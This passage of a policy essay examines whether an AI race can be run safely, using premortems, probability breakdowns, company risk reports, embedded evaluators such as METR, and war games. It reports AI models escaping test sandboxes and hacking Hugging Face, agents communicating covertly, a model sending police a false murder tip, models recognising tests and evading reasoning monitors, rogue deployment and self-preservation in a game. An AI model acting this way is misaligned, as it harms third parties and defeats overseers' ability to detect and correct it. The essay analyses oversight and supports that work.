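Health researchers have already done part of this for other methods of predicting risks. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) applied two such methods at a clinic for patients taking drugs that prevent blood clots, and compared the predicted risks with risks identified by looking back.

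Organisations that hold premortems regularly could make a similar check more easily. The managers at Savannah River could count how many of the 1,232 risks on their lists later happened, and how many of the problems they had were not on any list. The Pentagon can't do this for Miller and Rosenblum's sessions, because they kept no record.

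## The belief that an AI race can be run safely, broken into testable claims

Planners can hold a premortem on a night's bombing because they know what the plan is and what would count as failure. The belief that "we can race to advanced AI safely" is much vaguer. Some people who run governments and AI companies hold different versions of it, and an objection that refutes one may not apply to another.

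### Safe, or safer than the alternative

The Trump administration argued in its July 2025 AI plan, "Winning the Race", that whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's AI standards and gain economic and military benefits. That is a reason to want to win, but it doesn't show that racing is safe.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a safety reason for staying at the frontier in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and that the world could end up less safe.

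This is a comparative claim that racing is safer than letting a less careful rival lead. Anthropic doesn't make the much stronger claim that racing is safe. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risks, but writes that it can't guarantee the safety of the most advanced systems on its own.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careful company leads and 30 percent if a careless one does. The careful company is then right to stay ahead, although a 20 percent risk is far too high to call safe. Showing that its safeguards often fail refutes the absolute claim that it can run the race safely, but not the comparative claim that the race is safer with it in the lead.

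To attack the comparative claim, a challenger has to dispute the 30 percent or find another option. The rival may be no more careless than the careful company, and may be hurrying only because that company is. Left alone, it might slow down and reduce the risk to 15 percent. Or all the companies could slow down together, perhaps at a risk of 5 percent. In its September 2026 account of several safety incidents, Anthropic supported something similar, "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". Comparing only leading with stopping alone therefore leaves out the option Anthropic says it prefers, though no company can achieve it alone.

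Every competitor can also make the same argument. If two companies each believe they would be the more careful leader, at least one of them is wrong, just as two countries can't both have a 70 percent chance of winning a war.

### Five claims and their product

For a race to go as its supporters intend, roughly five things have to be true:

1. If we stop, our rivals will carry on regardless.
2. We can get ahead of them and stay ahead.
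3. We will spend part of that lead on safety.
4. We will notice dangerous failures in time.
5. If we notice one, our leaders will stop.

The chance that all five hold is the product of their probabilities, provided each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true:

five claims at 80 percent each: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33 percent

five claims at 90 percent each: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 59 percent

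To be 90 percent sure that an AI race can be run safely, someone would need to be about 98 percent sure of each of the five claims. Few people can justify that much certainty about a contest without precedent. When Friedman's officials said they were 90 percent sure, they were right 57 percent of the time. At that rate, all five claims would hold only 6 percent of the time.

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead. A dishonest devil's advocate could make a belief look less likely by dividing it into ten claims instead of five and giving each 80 percent, which multiplies to 11 percent. But if an 80 percent claim is split into two equally likely parts, each part should get about 89 percent, so that together they still multiply to 80 percent.

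People also tend to judge each claim separately, even though the claims affect one another. A company that is good at noticing trouble is probably good at stopping too. If 80 percent of companies would do both and the rest would do neither, the chance of both is 80 percent, not the 64 percent that multiplying 0.8 by 0.8 gives. The belief that rivals will carry on regardless, which is the main argument for joining the race, lowers the overall chance, because the surer leaders are of it, the more pointless stopping looks to them. If they would therefore stop only 40 percent of the time, and the other four claims stay at 80 percent, the chance that all five hold falls from 33 percent to 16.

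Finally, 33 percent is the chance that the plan works as intended, and the chance that things turn out well could be higher, because advanced AI might prove harmless even if nobody checks it. If there is a 40 percent chance of that, and the plan works a third of the time when AI isn't harmless, the chance of a good result is about 60 percent. A plan that works a third of the time may also still be better than the alternatives.

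So the product of the five numbers shouldn't settle the argument. Asking each person in the room for their own five numbers is more useful, because two officials who both call the race "risky but necessary" may find that one doubts the lead will last and the other doubts that anyone would stop.

### Whether rivals would carry on

The people best placed to know mostly say that rivals would carry on if one company slowed down. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested in early 2026 that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators, Semafor reported. Nick Moës, head of the policy organisation The Future Society, warned that if OpenAI kept slowing down while its competitors didn't, it risked being "replaced by Anthropic", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Regulators seem unlikely to step in soon. When it announced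 its new policy, Anthropic (2026) noted that governments now prioritised competitiveness and growth, and that safety had little traction at the federal level in the United States.

But these are predictions, some made by people with an interest in carrying on. In the February policy, Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which one company pauses and less careful ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen".

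Since then, some evidence has emerged that rivals might cooperate. OpenAI slowed its development after its models hacked another company in July. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging governments and companies to pace development jointly. Anthropic's corporate Twitter account endorsed it. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* found no endorsement from Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, or from their companies' accounts.

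This claim is hard to test largely because of the word "regardless". Most of these statements fit a company that would stop if the others did as well as they fit one that would never stop. Anthropic's policy includes conditional commitments, which apply only if the company can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A challenger could ask whether any competitor has made a matching offer, and whether any of them slowed down when OpenAI did. The answers would reveal little about Chinese developers, and a letter signed by employees of American companies is weak evidence about them too.

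### Getting ahead and using the lead

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply changed its view of how much time is left. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) started from an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as the historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecaster had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would contribute so much by November.

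All the forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development substantially. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible errors. Their methods give central dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028, but several rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures, so the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks.

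The forecast partly supports the claim that a company can get ahead. If one company moves at twice the old pace while a rival stays at the old pace, it gains a year's worth of progress every year. But a rival with good AI would speed up too, and it might not need to do the research at all. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training such a system, and perhaps the finished model. Anthropic's announcement cites a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable governments' hackers "currently not possible". A company may therefore keep its lead over another American company, but its lead over a government willing to steal looks fragile.

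A lead makes a race safer only if the leader uses it for safety. Anthropic has some evidence that safety rules changed its behavior. To comply with its earlier policy, it built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it began applying stricter safeguards at what it considered a reasonable cost. Under the new policy, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades itself on them, but it calls them public goals and "not hard commitments".

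Companies face strong pressure to use a lead for something other than safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington to push for a fast rollout of the company's latest model in the same month that it and other OpenAI models hacked another company. OpenAI later slowed down. But if the new forecast is right, companies have only months in which to use any lead, and Lifland and colleagues judge that companies are not on track to make AI researchers of that ability share their makers' aims. A challenger should ask a company how many months of its lead it would give up, and what it would do with them.

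### Noticing failures in time

The hack took place during tests of how well OpenAI's models could break into computers. The models were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI traced the incident back to May, when AI agents in its test environment began using an internal software store to communicate with one another in unexpected ways. In early July the agents compromised the store and caused an outage. The break-in at Hugging Face came later that month. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed several warning signs.

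Some failures at Anthropic went unnoticed for longer. In January 2026 an early version of one of its models attacked real computer systems during a test, and Anthropic did not find out until August. It had searched some 141,000 records of similar tests in July, but missed a group that included the record of this attack. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. That is reassuring, although Claude did the detailed review of the 9.2 million records flagged in the first pass of that scan, and it may share blind spots with the models it was checking.

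In October the company disclosed more incidents. On 18 July the model Claude Haiku 4.5, which was making up and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police hadn't known about it either. The tip did no damage because the website had marked it as spam.

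The other cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also had minimal impact. They included exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out two weeks later. It covers tests that the British government's AI Security Institute had run on the model Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed, in ways that affected real people and organisations. This time an outside tester spotted the problem and published it first, in August.

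A lab can also spot an incident and misunderstand why it happened. In July Anthropic thought its models had attacked real targets mainly because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that Mythos 5 had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue. When researchers changed the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

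Detection is improving. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an attempt to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a human. In a reconstruction of one incident, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. But one of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst incident because the model had described everything as a simulation. The company's checks before release also gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

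So far the harm has been small enough that late detection was usually acceptable, but that may change. If progress runs at twice its historical rate, 72 days will bring as much progress as nearly five months did before. AI systems may also have a reason to hide the most important failures. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without people knowing. Confidence of 80 percent in detecting such failures in time seems too high.

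### Stopping

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), of September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did.

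Anthropic gave three reasons besides the comparative argument.

The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. The company's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

Politics had also moved against regulation, and a company acting alone might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards, such as protection against the best government hackers.

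The third reason is the strongest. A company that promises something impossible will either break its promise or shut down, and it can fairly say that shutting down would hand the lead to others. The ambiguity is a less convincing reason for dropping a commitment to pause. Anthropic says it had applied the stricter safeguards in unclear cases anyway, so it already had a workable rule for acting under doubt. But the ambiguity did weaken its case to everyone else.

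According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that such promises are worthless. Anthropic's defence is that it changed the policy openly, before reaching the higher levels. That is better than quietly ignoring the policy afterwards, but it also means the company rewrote the rule before following it could require major sacrifices. A company that can revise its own policy whenever it likes is like the executives in William Boulding's experiments, whose own stopping rules did little to hold them back. By the end of May, Anthropic had issued three further versions.

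The best evidence that leaders will stop is that some have already stopped smaller things. OpenAI slowed down after July, and Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal testing after finding the incidents it disclosed in October. Both companies gave something up, and no rule appears to have forced them to. But each acted after an embarrassing failure that nobody could dispute, when stopping also helped protect its reputation. It would be much harder to pause on ambiguous evidence, with a rival a few months behind and no public pressure.

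### A premortem of the race

Suppose the leaders of an AI company and a few government officials hold a premortem on their shared belief that an AI race can be run safely. The facilitator asks them to imagine that it is 2030, their side led the race, and the race ended in catastrophe. They write down why, then ask which of those causes someone could check now.

| Why it went wrong | Could anyone check this now? |
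|---|---|
| Our main rival would have slowed down if we had, but we never made a serious offer | Partly. Make the offer, and find out whether anyone slowed when OpenAI did |
| Spies copied our training methods, and our lead was gone within weeks | Yes. Hire skilled hackers to try to steal them |
| We were five months ahead and spent all five on the next model | Yes. See how much computing power went to safety last year, and which safety goals we missed |
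| A model hid what it was doing, and our monitors accepted its explanation | Partly. Plant known failures and count how many the monitors catch |
| An engineer saw the problem in March, but nobody senior heard until June | Yes. Trace how long past warnings took to reach someone who could stop the work |
| The evidence was never quite clear, so every month we waited for one more study | Partly. Write down now which result would be enough |
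| We stopped, and the government told us to start again | Hardly. A war game might give a hint |
| Every safety test came back clean because the model knew it was a test | Not reliably |

A group could also use a ready-made scenario, such as *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which is detailed and has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. It would be better to read it after the private writing, because a vivid story can distract people from causes that only their group knows about.

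Planting failures is probably the most useful of these checks. Staff who don't run the monitors would slip 60 records of misbehaviour in among the records the monitors normally check, some with persuasive excuses in the model's reasoning like those of Mythos 5. They would count how many the monitors caught and how many days each took to reach a person with the authority to halt the work. Catching all 60 wouldn't prove that the monitors catch everything, since a monitor that misses 5 percent of such cases still has about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. The exercise also covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has thought of.

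The leaders could test their willingness to stop in a similar way. Someone could show them disguised descriptions of real incidents, including the one in May involving OpenAI's communicating agents, and ask which would have made them halt a project. If they say none of the early signs would have, they have learned that their plan depends on a failure too obvious to dispute, which may come too late.

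The last row of the table is the hardest to deal with. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, so a clean result could come from a safe model or from one that recognised the test. Israel had a similar problem with Hamas's intentions in 2023, and Dayan's remedy of keeping a margin that doesn't depend on the answer applies here too. A company could keep a powerful model off the internet however well it behaves. But somebody has to test that margin as well, because in all four incidents Anthropic examined in September, the model was supposed to have no internet access and a setup error had left it connected.

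## Challenge inside AI companies: embedded evaluators and risk reviews

To plant failures in an AI company's monitoring system, or measure how long its warnings take to reach the company's leaders, an evaluator needs access to the company's systems and permission to report the results. Outsiders had little of either until recently. Since 2025 some companies have let them read internal risk assessments, and a few evaluators now work in the companies' offices.

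METR, the nonprofit that estimated how fast Anthropic is progressing, has already run exercises of roughly this kind. According to METR's list of its work, one of its staff spent three weeks early in 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October, METR reported a similar attack on OpenAI's system by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group. Both exercises found new weaknesses. The companies had good reason to welcome them, because engineers can fix a weak monitor without the company having to reconsider its plans.

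### Risk reports and their reviewers

A risk report is a company's written assessment of how much danger its models pose. Anthropic published its first, a pilot, in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4 to be "very low, but not completely negligible". They defined sabotage as actions a model takes on its own, against its makers' wishes, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data.

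Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR reviewed drafts and had access to unpublished evidence. Both accepted the conclusion but criticised parts of the argument.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) questioned the strength of some of Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic relied heavily on behavioural tests, and METR thought Anthropic was too sure that the model had not recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic also cited trials in which its auditors had found flaws that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. METR objected that those flaws were broad and easy to trigger, so the trials revealed little about whether the auditors would catch a rare or subtle one.

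METR got its most useful result by asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, one of which was that training had not rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning. This matters because monitors read that reasoning to look for bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

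An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had dealt with the others. Bowman and colleagues say the whole exercise led to substantial changes in their account of the risks and supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models.

The objections reached the right people and changed both the report and some of the company's practices. They could hardly have changed a major decision, because none depended on the report. Customers were already using Opus 4, and Anthropic (2025) noted that the pilot was "not currently load-bearing" under its safety policy, since the model was not capable enough for the policy to require such a case.

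METR was more critical of a later report. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was small, that its questions were coarse and badly framed, and that people tend to give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

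METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed the problem with the survey, which mattered because Anthropic might use the same kind of survey on a model that could do the research.

METR published one review of the original text and another that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. In March it had likewise published reviews of two versions of a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. Readers can therefore see roughly what the criticism changed, which people outside Israeli intelligence cannot do for most of the Revision Department's papers.

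Outside review can also show when a company sounds surer in public than it is in private. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate at a speedup of just below two times and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

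### Arguing that something is safe

A company that assesses its own product usually hopes to keep selling it. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators require them for offshore oil platforms, for example. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, criticised safety cases in a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will read doubtful evidence in its favour. To counter this confirmation bias, she proposed that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

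A British air disaster in 2006 had already illustrated the problem. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about thirty years. He recommended renaming such documents "risk cases".

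Anthropic chose the name "risk report" for a similar reason. Bowman and colleagues wanted to describe the current risk without implying that it met a standard set in advance. But whatever the document was called, a company that found a high risk would still face an expensive decision.

Defenders of safety cases accept that confirmation bias is a danger but think a better procedure can contain it. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who develop methods for writing safety cases, want authors to search vigorously for "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail, and to record how they resolved each one so that reviewers can check. A written argument also gives critics specific claims to challenge. METR could find the miscounted survey answer because Anthropic had set out its evidence.

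That miscount also supports Leveson's argument, since counting a missing answer as a "no" presumably made the result look slightly more reassuring. It may have been a simple mistake, but people check less carefully for mistakes when they like the result.

METR also complained that the pilot did not specify which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently. If, before running its tests, a company listed the results that would change its conclusion, it would almost have a stopping condition.

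Leveson's remedy requires more than a review. METR's work on the pilot was peer review, in the Revision Department's terms. A devil's advocate would have written the complete case that Opus 4 was dangerous, and nobody published such a case.

### Evaluators in the office

In September 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who have nearly the same access to an AI company as its employees. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI.

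Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started. The team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR publishes its findings, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

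Three weeks later the public could see how much redaction this allowed. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated its conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

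That is a respectable reason, even on safety grounds, because publishing the details might speed up the race. But it would also justify hiding almost any good evidence about how a company is speeding up. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. So readers know what METR thinks and roughly how much is missing, but they can't check its reasoning.

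The assessment was closer to what the Revision Department called the "shadow" approach than to peer review. METR reviewed much of the same evidence as the company and reported its conclusions.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four organisations: the nonprofits METR and Transluce; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the full terms of its agreement, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the other three.

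| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and some of the researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, with a test of its monitors planned later | Versions of the model from that run, with records of its training, testing and monitoring |
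| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months and that Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

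Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI sees the text first and can request redactions. Transluce also may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This last restriction is serious for judging a race, because a company's most advanced models are often unreleased. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive the full findings, including those on internal models.

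Outside assessors may also have to wait before publishing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the public hears of them. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because announcing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. A delay makes less sense when assessors find that the company's whole safety argument is weak, because there may be no quick fix.

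Transluce writes that its access is not "employee-like", so its staff are not embedded evaluators in the sense Amodei and Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. An engineer outside that list whose warning OpenAI had ignored, as Lieutenant Siman-Tov's was ignored in 1973, could therefore not get Apollo's help without OpenAI's involvement.

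OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees not on the list. The replies are fair for a first attempt, but OpenAI didn't use them to explain why Altman promised employee-like access in September. Transluce expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

### Compared with the Revision Department

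Aman gave its internal critic a set of rights over several decades. Evaluators at AI companies have some of them.

| Right | Revision Department | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose its subject | Yes | Partly: it reviews the company's reports and also makes assessments of its own | Only within an agreed project |
| See the underlying evidence | Yes | Nearly as much as the company's own risk assessors | Selected material; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
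| Write without editing | Yes | No veto, but the company can redact | Controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| Reach the top directly | Yes, including national leaders | Publishes its findings for anyone to read | Yes, through the board's safety committee |
| Get an answer | Required for formal papers since 2008, though Aman ignored the rule at least once | Apparently no duty | Apparently no duty |

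The Revision Department never had the right to publish, and its naval warning could go unanswered for three years partly because nobody outside knew about it. Outsiders can demand a reply to a published finding. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. Within a week, White (2026) replied for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She declined to give the committee the missing evidence, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

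Anthropic's leaders can read everything METR found, so they can't blame missing evidence if they fail to act. The redactions are harmful because they hide some of those findings from people outside the company, including members of Parliament, who are among the few people who might make a company act when it doesn't want to.

When an evaluator objects, nobody at either company seems obliged to change course or even explain why not. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on development decisions. A company could fix this without giving up control by promising that its chief executive will answer each major finding in writing, and publish the answer, before the next big training run.

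### Money, secrecy and deadlines

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, though it used free access to the company's models. It announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it is unlikely to soften a report for lack of money. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either. Goodfire's position is less clear, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI worth over $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence.

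Evaluators depend on companies for access more than for money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't one, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Bank supervisors have legal authority, but an AI company might not invite back an evaluator who annoys it. The Revision Department's officers had a similar problem with the researchers they criticised.

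This doesn't show that METR has gone easy on anyone. METR told Anthropic that the February report failed to support its own conclusion, and the company let METR in again. But METR agreed with the conclusion itself. A real test would come if an evaluator concluded that the company should not proceed.

Confidentiality can hide less than it did in November. Early in 2026, METR ran a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Rivals would probably gain more from learning how fast a company is improving its models than from learning whether those models misbehave. If so, the public will learn least about the pace of improvement, even though that matters most for judging the race.

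Reviews are also slow. METR began its official review of the pilot on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October, and it published its verdict on the February 2026 report in May. Such reviews can improve the next report, but they come too late to stop the release of a model that customers are already using. METR also tests some models before release, but even then a tester may not see the final product. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A company could agree not to release a model until reviewers have finished, but it would risk a rival releasing one first.

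### Who argues against racing?

Nearly all of this work tests models and safeguards. If an evaluator finds a hole in a monitor, the company can fix it and keep racing, and a finding that nothing is wrong doesn't show that the company should build the next model as fast as it can. The evaluators' job mostly doesn't include examining the beliefs that rivals would carry on regardless, that a lead will last and that leaders would stop in time. METR's estimate of research speed is a partial exception, because it bears on how much time is left.

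Anthropic defends its strategy in its risk reports. The August 2026 report includes a section on the benefits of the company operating at the frontier, according to the contents listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR has published reviews of the sections on misalignment and automated research. Someone should review the benefits section just as closely, since it contains the argument for taking the risks covered in the other sections.

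No AI company appears to have publicly given anyone the job of arguing that it should not be racing. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team may be the closest to an internal devil's advocate, but its published review of the pilot was about the risk from a model. Arguing against racing would be an awkward job because it implies that the company's founders may have been wrong to enter the race, whereas a company can delay a model without admitting a large mistake. The experiments on dissent also suggest that the company should choose someone who really believes the case, but many such people would not want to work there.

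On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, challenged Anthropic from outside by organising a statement that called it "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the company's dropped commitment to pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

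The signers are varied enough that Anthropic can't easily dismiss the statement as the view of one camp. That also makes it less useful as advice, because people who want AI to go faster and people who want it to stop can agree that Anthropic is inconsistent but disagree about what it should do next. Calling Anthropic unsafe doesn't refute its argument that someone more careless would otherwise lead.

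Anthropic usually answers such critics with that argument. White's letter to Parliament, sent about two weeks after the statement, does not mention it but touches on the same complaint. She pointed to Amodei's call in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and to his new essay proposing legislation that would include a speed limit on self-improving AI. A company can sincerely want such a law and still race until it passes, which is roughly what the signers accuse Anthropic of doing.

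## War games and structured debates as tests of governments' beliefs about AI

An evaluator inside an AI company can test the company's monitors but can't find out whether China would match an American slowdown, or whether a president would support a company that wanted to stop. A government that encourages an AI race relies on answers to such questions. Researchers have tried examining them through war games, in which people act out a race or a crisis, and through long structured debates between people who disagree.

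### Three games

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about an AI race. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. They announce their moves, and a moderator tells them the consequences. Its designers wanted decision-makers to "stress-test their assumptions", according to the *Intelligence Rising* page from CSER, a Cambridge University research centre.

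TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China to hold back its AI development. The moderator told them this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. Racing tended to make the simulated world less stable. Teams often reached international agreements, but these were fragile, and cybersecurity and sudden crises could change the course of a game. These findings are best taken as things to watch for, because Avin helped create the game and facilitators' memories are a poor guide to how often something happened.

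The AI Futures Project bases its game on its *AI 2027* scenario. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes a session with about a dozen players in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. One player was the US president, another was the president's chief of staff, and a single player represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and AI improved at the pace the scenario forecasts. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

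RAND's "Day After" exercises take only two hours and need no preparation, so busy officials can attend. Ten to 16 people usually play the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency:

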